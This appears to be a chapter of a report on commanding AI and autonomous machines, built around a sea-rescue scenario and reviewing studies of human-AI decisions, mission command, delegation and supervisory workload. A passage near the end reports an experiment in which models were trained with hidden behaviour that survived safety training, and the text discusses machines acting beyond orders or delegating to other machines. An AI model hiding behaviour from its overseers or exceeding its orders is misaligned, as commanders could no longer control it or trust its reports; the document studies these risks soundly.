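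A rescue service could apply this by letting the program sort the pictures it classifies with high confidence and sending the rest to the coordinator without the program's classification. The service would first have to check that the high-confidence classifications are accurate, because the program could otherwise discard pictures of survivors.

Language models have not removed the difficulty. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources. Those who could also consult a large language model had a median score of 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage did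 not carry over to the physicians who could consult it.

### Combining answers by rule

A team can avoid the problem of deference if no member has to defer to another. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform, along with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had already entered there. They gave the same cases to five language models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large), all released in 2023 or early 2024. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses in order.

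The researchers combined the lists with a scoring rule. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate set of cases. Suppose a physician and a model have equal weights. The physician lists pneumonia and then heart failure, and the model lists a blood clot and then pneumonia. Pneumonia gets 1.5 points, the blood clot 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the joint answer is pneumonia even though the model ranked it second.

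Pairing one physician with one model gave better results than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases an individual physician had named it. Wrong answers were scattered over many diseases while right ones coincided, so adding up the points favoured the right ones.

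The physicians and models never interacted, so the results are evidence for combining judgments but tell us little about teamwork. The platform's editors may also have preferred instructive cases to very common or very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues think the improvement is probably the most a clinic could expect. The best model gained the least from a physician's help, which suggests that today's much stronger models would gain even less.

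Compared with the 2024 trial, these results suggest that a good deal is lost when a person combines the answers by judgment rather than by a rule. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so comparing them can't show how much. A rule also works only with answers that can be added up. A search coordinator could use one to combine her ranking of the areas with the program's, but not to include a skipper's remark that the wreckage looks too old, unless somebody has decided beforehand how much weight to give such remarks.

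### New products at Procter & Gamble

The best-known field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), studied creative work by 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, they developed ideas for real problems in their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a program built on GPT-4. Expert judges who didn't know which condition each proposal came from scored the 550 proposals for quality.

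| Condition | Quality compared with a person alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

A person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but the two groups' proposals looked much alike when they used AI. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). A second person added almost nothing to the score of a person who already had AI.

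The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it covers only the first comparison. Length may also explain part of the gain. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and about 890 with it, and the judges may have mistaken thoroughness for quality. Each participant or pair began with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37 per cent for those using AI, which counts in favour of people's judgment. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

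A commander might want this kind of AI to draw up options before an operation, but should test separately how well people choose among those options.

### Crews in simulated missions

In a search, unlike a diagnosis or a product proposal, team members act at the same time and get in each other's way. Experiments in simulated missions are closer to command, but they rarely compare the team with the machine alone, because the machine often can't do the mission by itself.

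Nathan McNeese, Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and their colleagues developed the idea of a synthetic teammate, a software agent that replaces one human in a crew flying an uncrewed aircraft in a simulator. Lyons and colleagues quote a definition from this work that requires such an agent to do both the task and the teamwork that a human in that position would do. That teamwork includes offering information before anyone asks, which Lyons and colleagues associate with better-performing human teams. In the coastal search, an aircraft that is about to photograph a drifting raft should tell the boat crew where the raft is heading. If the skipper has to ask, he loses time, and he will ask only if he knows the aircraft is there.

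How a team divides its work can matter as much as who is on it. In a 2019 experiment, 24 people each managed several simulated uncrewed vehicles defending a base, with help from a teammate that was a person for some participants and software for others. In the operator-driven structure, the participant supervised the teammate. In the role-driven structure, the two worked as a team, each with a role. Every participant tried both structures at two levels of mission complexity, in 30-minute trials.

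Teams with the role-driven structure did better on every measure of performance, and participants reported less workload. A likely reason is that supervision takes time. If the coordinator has to assign every sighting and each assignment takes 20 seconds, 30 sightings take her ten minutes. If each aircraft's role already determines which sightings it handles, she can spend most of that time on the difficult ones.

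Teams with a human teammate performed no better than teams with a software teammate, but they communicated more, and participants considered the human more trustworthy and reliable. With only 24 participants split between the two kinds of teammate, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance. The evidence that the role-driven structure helped is stronger because each person tried both structures, but it applies to missions whose tasks the designers could sort into roles beforehand.

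A machine that does its own part well can also harm the team. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) built a game in which a person and a software agent catch moving targets for a joint score. They compared an agent that ignored its partner with four that made some allowance for the person. The agent that ignored its partner scored the highest of the five, but when targets were scarce, its human partners scored lower than those of any other agent. It often caught targets they were already chasing, which wasted their effort.

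When there were few targets, teams with the ignoring agent had the highest joint scores, closely followed by teams with a more considerate agent called Omit. When there were many targets, teams with Omit scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants nevertheless chose the ignoring agent in only 20 to 23 per cent of direct comparisons. They preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and neither their own score nor the agent's predicted their choice.

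For a commander, this means that neither the machine's own score nor the crew's preference is a good substitute for measuring the team's performance. A machine that accommodates its human teammates may lower the score only slightly, as Omit did. It also keeps people active, which Bainbridge thought necessary if they are to take over when something fails.

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into three-member groups for ten-minute text discussions in August and September 2025. Some groups included one or two AI members. The researchers didn't tell participants this until afterwards, and participants were poor at detecting which members were AI. Supportive AI members improved the quality of discussion. Contrarian AI members, which questioned and disagreed, lowered it and reduced psychological safety, the shared belief that members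 can speak up without being embarrassed or punished.

A machine added to a staff to challenge the commander's plans may therefore make officers less willing to raise their own objections. But the experiment doesn't show that this would happen among people who know each other, know which member is the machine and have been told why it disagrees.

### From the laboratory to real commands

Most participants in the experiments on human-AI decisions had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants couldn't find out when to trust the AI.

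Ten of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants learned the outcome. Teams tended to do better with this feedback, though the evidence for a difference is tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Teams given explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31), while those given both probably did better (g = +0.30), based on only 24 results. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to test its effect, so something else about the studies could account for the pattern. Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can do together.

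Military staffs and rescue crews train for months and work with the same equipment for years, so by this argument they should do better than the teams in the average experiment. But practice helps only if people learn the results of their decisions. A coordinator who dismisses a shape in the water during a real search may not find out for days whether it was a survivor, or may never find out. Exercises can provide this feedback because the organisers know where they put the dummies.

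The experiments also leave out much of what commanders have to deal with. Each case usually has one right answer, a wrong choice harms nobody, and the AI works throughout. But Onnasch's comparison of degrees of automation found the losses when the machine failed and a person had to take over. Accuracy scores also don't measure how long decisions take. If the coordinator in the first example spends 30 seconds on each of the 35 disagreements, she delays the boats by 17.5 minutes and gets only a few more or fewer pictures right.

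Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that the person and the AI can each do alone, which excludes some of the best reasons for forming a team. For example, if a boat and an aircraft can rescue a drifting survivor only together, the team can't do worse than the better of the two working alone. The laboratory findings apply to narrower decisions within the mission, such as whether a picture shows a person or which area to search next.

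For those decisions, the evidence that people misjudge when to defer is fairly strong, because it comes from professional radiologists and physicians as well as volunteers. The loss varied so much between experiments that its size is a poor guide to what any particular command would lose. To measure its own loss, a service can replay recorded searches with the coordinator alone, the program alone and the two together, and afterwards tell the coordinators which shapes were people. It should record how long each decision took and whether it was right.

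## Giving orders to machines by stating intent

An evening's search involves thousands of decisions. One is whether a picture shows a person, and the aircraft make most of the others without a coordinator's approval. No coordinator could approve every turn they take. Generals had the same problem with subordinates they could neither see nor reach, so armies told subordinates what to achieve and why, and left them to work out how.

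### Mission command

Giving orders by stating intent is called mission command. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021) traces it to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, when mass armies became too large to direct with the communications available. Most NATO armies adopted it only late in the Cold War.

Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command, which they take from earlier research. The commander establishes the intent, decides who does what, sets rules and limits, and monitors progress. The intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. A coordinator might tell a skipper: "Search the bay south of the point so that we can rule it out before dark. Start inshore, because wreckage has washed up there. Stay outside the reef, and call me if the swell stops you." If fog covers the inshore half, the skipper can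 start offshore without calling, because he knows the purpose is to finish searching the bay before dark.

The skipper's decision is an example of disciplined initiative, which means acting on one's own judgment, within set limits, to reach the commander's end state. Australian doctrine treats this initiative as a duty. It depends on mutual trust, because the coordinator must believe that the skipper is competent and honest, and the skipper must believe that the coordinator will stand by him if a reasonable decision turns out badly. US Army doctrine, as quoted in the US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, also requires competence, mutual trust and shared understanding.

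### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct machines in the same way, and call this "meaningful human command". They object to "meaningful human control" because they think it requires an operator to supervise the machine directly and be able to intervene. An enemy can jam the radio link needed for this supervision, and waiting for a person loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. Armies also already assign responsibility through command rather than constant supervision. The term "meaningful human command" comes from S. K. Devitt, who proposed in 2023 that commanders write "advance control directives" for weapons, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care.

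These objections are convincing against constant supervision, which few people demand. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that a person can have control without steering remotely, as long as they have enough awareness, time and power to step in. A coordinator who sets limits beforehand and can recall an aircraft whenever the radio works could fairly claim to have both control and command.

Later work revisited a 2020 assessment by R. J. Bunker for the Association of the United States Army to find out how much of mission command a machine can take part in.

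| Can the principle apply to a machine? | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Partly | Yes |
| Orders that state a result | Partly | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, if confidence in how the machine functions is enough |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, inside limits on what it may do |

Both assessments rule out mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander. They differ on shared understanding largely because Hepworth and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a machine's ability to hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. Bunker's doubts extended to moral situations. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured the machine's side of shared understanding,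 so their "yes" is premature.

Intent and mission orders are easier, because planning software can work from a desired result and a set of limits once somebody has put them into a form it can process. A machine can show initiative in the sense that it can find a route nobody programmed. On risk acceptance, Hepworth and colleagues point out that machines are good at calculating risks. But accepting a risk requires having something to lose, and an aircraft has nothing to lose, so the coordinator who launches it into a squall accepts the risk.

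The revised answers are based largely on an invented story. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take the soldier to surgery, and it proposes a fast exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the order back and sets off.

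Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander receives the message partway through and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, but the commander never told the vehicle whether to wait for a reply, or what to do if no reply could come. That was left to its fail-safe settings, which gave it more freedom when it lost contact. Whoever approved those settings therefore made the most important decision of the journey, probably months before the soldier was hit. The story clearly illustrates the idea, but it is not evidence that a real vehicle would choose well, because Hepworth and colleagues controlled both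 the vehicle and the outcome.

### What an order must contain

The missing instruction shows why an order to a machine has to be more complete than one to a skipper. In *Delegation Architectures*, Christopher Miller, who designs ways for people to delegate to automation, lists five ways to give a subordinate work. A supervisor can set a goal, lay down a plan, name things to avoid, name things to include, or give a "policy", which ranks outcomes by their value for situations too varied to foresee. Each creates a different duty. A subordinate given a goal may use any means to reach it, while one given a plan must follow it whatever the result. Under any of the first four, the subordinate must report if it can't comply.

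"Search the eastern area" could be a goal or a plan. If it is a goal, an aircraft should go back over a strip of sea where glare spoiled the pictures. If it is a plan, the aircraft flies each track once and goes home. A skipper would know which the coordinator meant, but she has to tell the aircraft. Her order to aircraft three might read:

- Purpose: Find people in the water while the boats still have light to reach them. You have finished when you have a clear picture of every part of the area and have reported every possible survivor.
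- Permitted actions: Choose your own tracks, and repeat any that gave poor pictures. Circle a possible survivor for up to ten minutes. Stay between 60 and 100 metres above the sea. Don't give tasks to other aircraft.
- Area: The 12 square kilometres marked on the chart. Aircraft four is working beyond the eastern boundary at the same height.
- Time: Start at 17:00. Leave by 19:30, or when your battery falls to 25 per cent.
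- Priorities: Keep clear of other craft first, report possible survivors second, and finish the area third.
- When to ask: Ask before you cross a boundary or circle for longer than ten minutes. If you no longer expect to finish on time, report that at once and recommend what to do.
- Lost contact: Finish your current track. After ten minutes of silence, climb to 150 metres and fly to the harbour mouth, where reception is good. Send your log when contact returns.

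The purpose includes a test of completion so that the aircraft can check whether it has finished. The aircraft may not give tasks to other aircraft because Hepworth and colleagues expect machines to split up their missions and delegate the parts to other machines. Without this ban, the coordinator could find aircraft four following an order that no person gave.

The priorities matter because time is short. At 15 metres a second, photographing a strip 100 metres wide, the aircraft covers 5.4 square kilometres an hour. It needs about two hours and 13 minutes for the whole area, which leaves 17 minutes. That is enough time to circle one possible survivor for ten minutes, but not to do the same for a second. Under the order, the aircraft circles the second one anyway and leaves the last few tracks unflown, and the coordinator hears about the gap while she can still send a boat.

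Even staying inside a boundary is harder for a machine than it seems. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), US Air Force test pilot Greg Search describes an early flight of an uncrewed combat aircraft. Its software had to hold a height and speed within a mapped area and work out which way to turn to stay inside. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search took over and put the aircraft on a heading the team had planned beforehand. The coordinator should therefore ask to see the aircraft's intended tracks before launch, much as an officer asks a subordinate to repeat an order back.

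### A case the coordinator did not foresee

At 18:20, aircraft three photographs two people clinging to a fish box, 300 metres inside the eastern boundary. They are drifting towards the boundary at half a metre a second and will cross it in ten minutes. The radio link fails before the picture reaches the coordinator.

A human pilot with the same order would probably see that it didn't fit the situation. The boundary is there to keep aircraft apart and avoid searching the same water twice. The lost-contact instruction was written for a silent aircraft with nothing urgent to report, but this one has the most important report of the evening. The pilot might note the position, fly to the nearest boat, a kilometre away, and rock the wings until the crew followed. The coordinator hadn't mentioned doing this, but she would have wanted it.

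What the aircraft does depends on how its software interprets the order. If the software treats each instruction as a rule, the aircraft circles for ten minutes, climbs, and flies six kilometres to the harbour mouth. The coordinator learns about the two people roughly 17 minutes after the aircraft found them, by which time they have drifted about 500 metres. If the software gives the purpose more weight than the rules, the aircraft might follow the people over the boundary into the path of aircraft four, and still nobody would know they were there. An aircraft controlled by a language model might lead the boat to them, but it might also do either of the above, and its choice might change if engineers repeated the case.

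The coordinator could add a line telling any aircraft that loses contact while it has a possible survivor in view to fly to the harbour mouth at once. That would save ten minutes in this case. Skippers usually know without being told which limits are fixed and which they may exceed for the sake of the purpose, so a more general improvement is to mark the difference for the aircraft. The separation from aircraft four would be fixed, while the ten minutes of circling could be flexible.

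Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls the unstated rules behind an instruction its "backplane". A football captain doesn't have to tell players not to shoot their opponents, because everyone on the field knows the rules of society and of the game. Machines have small pieces of a backplane, such as a default return point for lost signals or a warning when fuel runs low. Miller wants them to check each order against these defaults and report any conflict before starting. Such a check might have revealed that "finish your current track" makes no sense for an aircraft that is circling. A coordinator who gives an order also relies on all the defaults the designers built in, whether or not she has read them.

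### Delegation by playbook

A coordinator may not have time to write out every order in full. Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed using a playbook like a sports team's, in which a short name stands for a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. The supervisor and the machines must share a model of how each task breaks down into smaller ones, as they explain in *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. The supervisor can then give orders at any level of detail.

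Miller describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator picks a play such as "airfield denial" and must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software can work out the rest, or the operator can open the play and settle details such as whether the aircraft fly in formation. The operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. The software reports when it can't produce a plan, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's range.

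Our coordinator might need to give only the area and the finishing time for a play called "area search". In mist she might open the play's settings and narrow each strip from 100 metres to 60. One aircraft would then cover 3.24 square kilometres an hour and take about three hours and 42 minutes to search the eastern area. The software should report that one aircraft can't meet the 19:30 limit, and she could decide whether to add a second or search a smaller area.

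Experiments support the idea in a simple setting. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opposing robots. They directed their robots by using plays, by setting points for them to travel to, or both. As the title indicates, the flexible interface improved performance. But researchers who design both the game and its plays can make them fit each other, which nobody can do for a real event such as a storm. The results are a good reason to offer operators plays along with manual control, but they are weak evidence about what happens when no play fits.

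A playbook has no plan for the two people on the fish box unless somebody has already thought of that situation. But once the service has written a play for a survivor in view with no radio, it can test the play, teach it to every coordinator and give it a name that takes two seconds to say.

### Subordinates who cannot answer for their acts

Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, makes a more ambitious case for command in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026). He thinks the US military should treat AI agents as subordinates instead of telling its staff to "use" them, because agents, unlike tools, can choose to break rules. At home he runs dozens of agents that find and buy underpriced computer hardware. He gives them an intent and expects them to keep working when they can't reach him.

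A human subordinate who accepts a task also becomes answerable for it. Nichols argues that commanders can pass tasks to agents, but not answerability. Superiors can retrain, dismiss or punish a person who fails. They can withdraw an agent, but it has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander who put it to work must therefore answer for the whole risk, including the risk from tasks that agents give to other agents.

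Nichols and Hepworth and colleagues both want commanders to direct machines by intent, but they differ on who is accountable. Hepworth and colleagues look to the controls and norms of the whole human-machine team and describe accountability at the level of the military unit, while Nichols places it on one officer. His position fits better with the Australian doctrine that command belongs to an individual, never a group. It is also safer in practice, because if an entire unit is accountable for aircraft three, each member can reasonably assume someone else has read its lost-contact settings.

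If one person is to own the risk, that person needs real power over the machine. Nichols warns that an agent running on a supplier's servers depends on both its unit and the supplier, and that a contract dispute could disable it before an enemy does anything. So he wants units to control the models they rely on. He proposes giving about six officers an agentic unit each for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations, use no physical force, and record every order, model version and human intervention.

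INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command* takes the opposing view, that agents acting as "primary drivers" are fundamentally inappropriate for military command. Human commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace of decisions. Fast systems on opposing sides could react to each other until events escalated beyond anyone's control. Nichols's orders would include abort criteria and escalation thresholds, but these reduce the danger only as far as their writers foresee how a crisis will develop.

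Nichols concedes that running agents in his basement proves nothing about combat, and that nobody audits him. When his agents fail, he loses his own money. His argument about answerability still holds because it depends on what agents are, not on how well his perform. But a commander who accepts responsibility for a risk still doesn't know how large it is, and accepting responsibility doesn't prevent two aircraft from colliding.

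### What Australian officers said

Officers may not be willing to command machines this way even if the machines are ready. Neads and colleagues interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. Many officers doubted that mission command works as intended even among people. One called it good doctrine that only "the rare officer" practises. Video feeds and digital maps let senior commanders interfere in small decisions from far away, and one officer complained that authority had gone to the people who knew least about the situation. Others thought mission command was working well, with commanders more closely supervising subordinates they trusted less.

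The same could happen with search aircraft. A coordinator who has a live picture from aircraft three may start choosing its turns. The service would then have paid for an autonomous aircraft but be using it as a remote-controlled one, flown by a distracted coordinator. One officer said that commanders dislike decisions they haven't made themselves, especially when machines make them.

The officers thought trust would have to come from practice. Neads and colleagues describe a British exercise in which a new digital map showed old positions for some friendly units because the network was too slow. Staff began checking every position by radio and eventually abandoned the system for paper maps. People tend to forgive a colleague's mistake more easily than a machine's. Some officers worried about the opposite problem, that weak commanders would leave their decisions to the machine, or that a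 commander who overruled it would struggle to justify doing so in court.

Seventeen officers are too few to show how common these views are in the army. The interviews also predate today's AI agents, and they record what officers expected, which may differ from what they would do. They are mainly useful for showing that people can trust machines too much or too little, so a service needs grounds for trust that don't depend on how a coordinator feels about machines.

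### What testing can replace

A coordinator trusts a skipper partly because of their shared training. For an autonomous aircraft, tests of how well it holds its height in wind or keeps to a boundary can replace much of that training as a basis for trust. But machine abilities combine less predictably than human ones. Anyone who can bring a boat alongside a survivor in heavy seas can surely read a chart, whereas Nichols cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that represents 30 hours of human work but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

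Hepworth and colleagues expect robots to have an equivalent of rank that indicates what they are suited for. This could mislead a commander, because a corporal's rank implies a range of ordinary abilities that nobody needs to check, and a robot might lack any of them. A certificate for a machine should therefore list the tasks and conditions that testers tried.

Search also wants to judge aircraft by task. He suggests that software trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area of a different shape. Simulators could measure how reliable an agent is at each task, provided the simulated sensor data resemble what it will receive in flight. However, a bug in the latest software update can make even a perfect training record an unreliable guide to performance.

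The number of tests also limits how much assurance a certificate can give. If an aircraft completes 300 test searches without crossing a boundary, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A service that flies six aircraft on 50 searches a year could then expect up to three crossings annually. This estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

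Fear of sanctions also supports trust. A skipper who invents entries in the log may lose his licence, but that threat doesn't deter an aircraft. Engineers can partly make up for this with records that the aircraft can't alter and separate software that blocks forbidden actions. In 2014, Miller thought supervisors of machines had one less worry, because machines had never deliberately misled anyone about following instructions. Nichols points to a later experiment in which Anthropic trained models to have hidden behaviour that survived safety training. The experiment shows that a model can pass its training and still behave in ways its commander would never accept. It doesn't show that machines often deceive people, because the researchers put the behaviour there on purpose.

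Such a fault would probably be in all six aircraft, since they run the same software, but engineers who find it in one can check and correct the others.

Common sense about purpose is the hardest support to replace, because tests cover only situations that somebody has imagined. A service can at least ask people who didn't write the order to invent awkward cases, then try those cases on both the aircraft and experienced skippers. If the skippers lead a boat to the two people on the fish box but the aircraft flies to the harbour, the coordinator knows which part of her order to revise. If the skippers disagree with each other, the order was probably unclear.

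The coordinator will still see things that no test covered. Search argues that operators should stop assuming that every surprise is a malfunction, because much of the reason for having an agent is that it can find solutions people didn't expect. If aircraft three suddenly leaves its track and heads for a boat, it may have found survivors or have a fault, and she may have only seconds to decide what to do. She can let it continue over open water, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. If a helicopter is near, she should order aircraft three away and then find out why it left its track.

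## How many machines one person can supervise

The coordinator can respond to aircraft three's sudden turn only if she isn't too busy with the other five aircraft to notice it. Each aircraft she adds covers more sea but takes more of her attention, until she can't give any of them enough. Researchers can estimate how many aircraft it takes to reach that limit from a few measured times, but people often reach it sooner than the simplest estimate predicts.

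### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can control at once. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) studied it with simulated search robots. The usual estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance.

Suppose each search aircraft can work for 120 seconds before it needs the coordinator, who then spends 20 seconds on it. A full cycle lasts 140 seconds and takes 20 seconds of her time, so she can fit seven aircraft into it:

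fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time
= neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1
= 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7

The operator finishes with the seventh aircraft just as the first needs attention again. A car has almost no neglect time, so a driver can control only one. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out.

This calculation assumes that no machine ever waits for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that an aircraft may have to wait because its operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to the denominator:

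fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft waits 20 seconds, the answer falls to 120 ÷ 40 + 1 = 4. Workload is another reason to stay well below seven aircraft, which would keep the coordinator constantly busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Even without any waiting, five aircraft would keep her busy for 100 of every 140 seconds, or 71 per cent.

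In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Waiting time averaged 264 seconds when the operator failed to notice that an aircraft needed attention, compared with 35 seconds when aircraft were in a queue. Including the measured waiting times in the formula reduced the number of aircraft it predicted one person could supervise in the busier sessions by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on which decision aid people had.

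The smallest drop was with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators still sometimes overlooked aircraft that needed a new plan. Another aid warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that aircraft spent longer waiting. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a rescue service should check whether a program that recommends better plans also distracts its coordinator from the aircraft.

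### When machines need help at once

The formula treats the machines as identical and independent, and as needing help one at a time. A squall that hits all six search aircraft at once breaks that assumption. If each needs 20 seconds of help, the last one waits 100 seconds for the coordinator, and at 15 metres a second it flies 1.5 kilometres in that time. If the squall makes each problem take a minute to solve, the last aircraft waits five minutes. Machines that share weather, software and a radio network are likely to need help together, so a service has to plan for short peaks in demand as well as the average workload.

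Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Adding robots slows the choice, and more varied situations slow the recall. Neglect time can be shorter in practice than in tests of the robot alone. Olsen and Wood's users often redirected robots before they reached a dead end, or gave them shorter tasks because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

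Better scheduling can recover some of the loss. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster when a scheduling rule chose which one the person should help next than when the person helped them first come, first served. The largest manageable team was never smaller than the basic fan-out estimate. This is more optimistic than Cummings and Mitchell's result, but a large team may survey more ground even if some robots stand idle. Idle robots are acceptable in mapping, but less so in a search where an idle aircraft may be drifting away from a survivor.

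### A hundred vehicles and one commander

One person can supervise more machines if each order directs a group of them. If each 20-second order directs ten aircraft, a fan-out of seven groups means 70 aircraft. DARPA's OFFSET programme tried this with small ground vehicles and aircraft at US Army training sites built to look like towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report on one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and firmly conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

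The commander wore a virtual reality headset and could not see the vehicles directly. On the main test days, the team set out 81 to 93 real vehicles and added 30 to 125 simulated ones. On 16 November, one commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. After 30 simulated vehicles joined, the same commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The "hundred" therefore counts all the vehicles used during a shift, and fewer were moving at any one moment. Aircraft batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and the exercise's mock enemies disabled many vehicles soon after they left.

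The commander started each phase of a plan the team had written beforehand, ordered extra searches of particular buildings, and recalled or moved vehicles that had blocked one another. Software usually chose which vehicles would carry out an order, planned their routes and sent aircraft home when their batteries ran low. Other people watched for danger, changed batteries and told the commander which plans and orders to issue. Printed tags that the vehicles' cameras could easily identify stood in for people and bombs, so the commander didn't have to decide whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a civilian.

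To measure workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise, which software combined into an estimate every five seconds. The software classified 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 per cent, as overload. The share was 16 per cent during the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the commander was trying to issue orders through a failing communications system.

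Later that day, strong wind caused aircraft of one model to fall out of the sky almost as soon as they launched. The commander couldn't immediately call the others back because a technical fault kept their positions from reaching the display. One commander described feeling "red lined" when he couldn't rely on the software to choose vehicles. He had to pick out simulated aircraft one by one, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

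These results are good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm through group orders. They are weaker evidence about workload because there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Visual workload is probably a major part of the job. A rescue coordinator who has to judge unclear pictures would have a different job from the OFFSET commander's, even with the same number of aircraft.

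### The arithmetic of approval

Group orders save little time if a person must approve each thing the machines propose. Suppose the planning program and the aircraft together produce 240 recommendations an hour, and a proper check of each takes 90 seconds. Each hour then brings six hours of checking. The service needs six reviewers who never pause, or nine to keep each one below 70 per cent busy.

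A single reviewer can properly check 40 of the 240 recommendations that arrive each hour, leaving 200 waiting. After three hours, 600 will be waiting, which is 15 hours of work, and a recommendation to send a boat to a drifting survivor will be useless long before she reaches it. To keep up, she can spend only 15 seconds on each. That may be enough to see that a picture shows something orange, but not to compare it with the last boat's report. Those 240 approvals will look the same in the log as careful ones unless the service also records how long each took.

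A reliable program makes careful review harder in one respect. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, quick approval will seem to work nearly all the time. Companies whose staff review AI-written code have the same problem.

### Automation bias and taking over

More time won't help a reviewer who assumes the machine is right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The Straits Times column on human control of AI describes drivers who followed navigation systems into rivers and students who followed robots away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgment as one's own.

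People can also give a program's predictions too little weight, as the radiologists who worked with CheXpert did. Telling every reviewer to be more sceptical could therefore make some of them perform worse. Reviewers need to know where a particular program tends to fail. According to the column, airlines learned to teach pilots how each automatic mode works and how it can go wrong.

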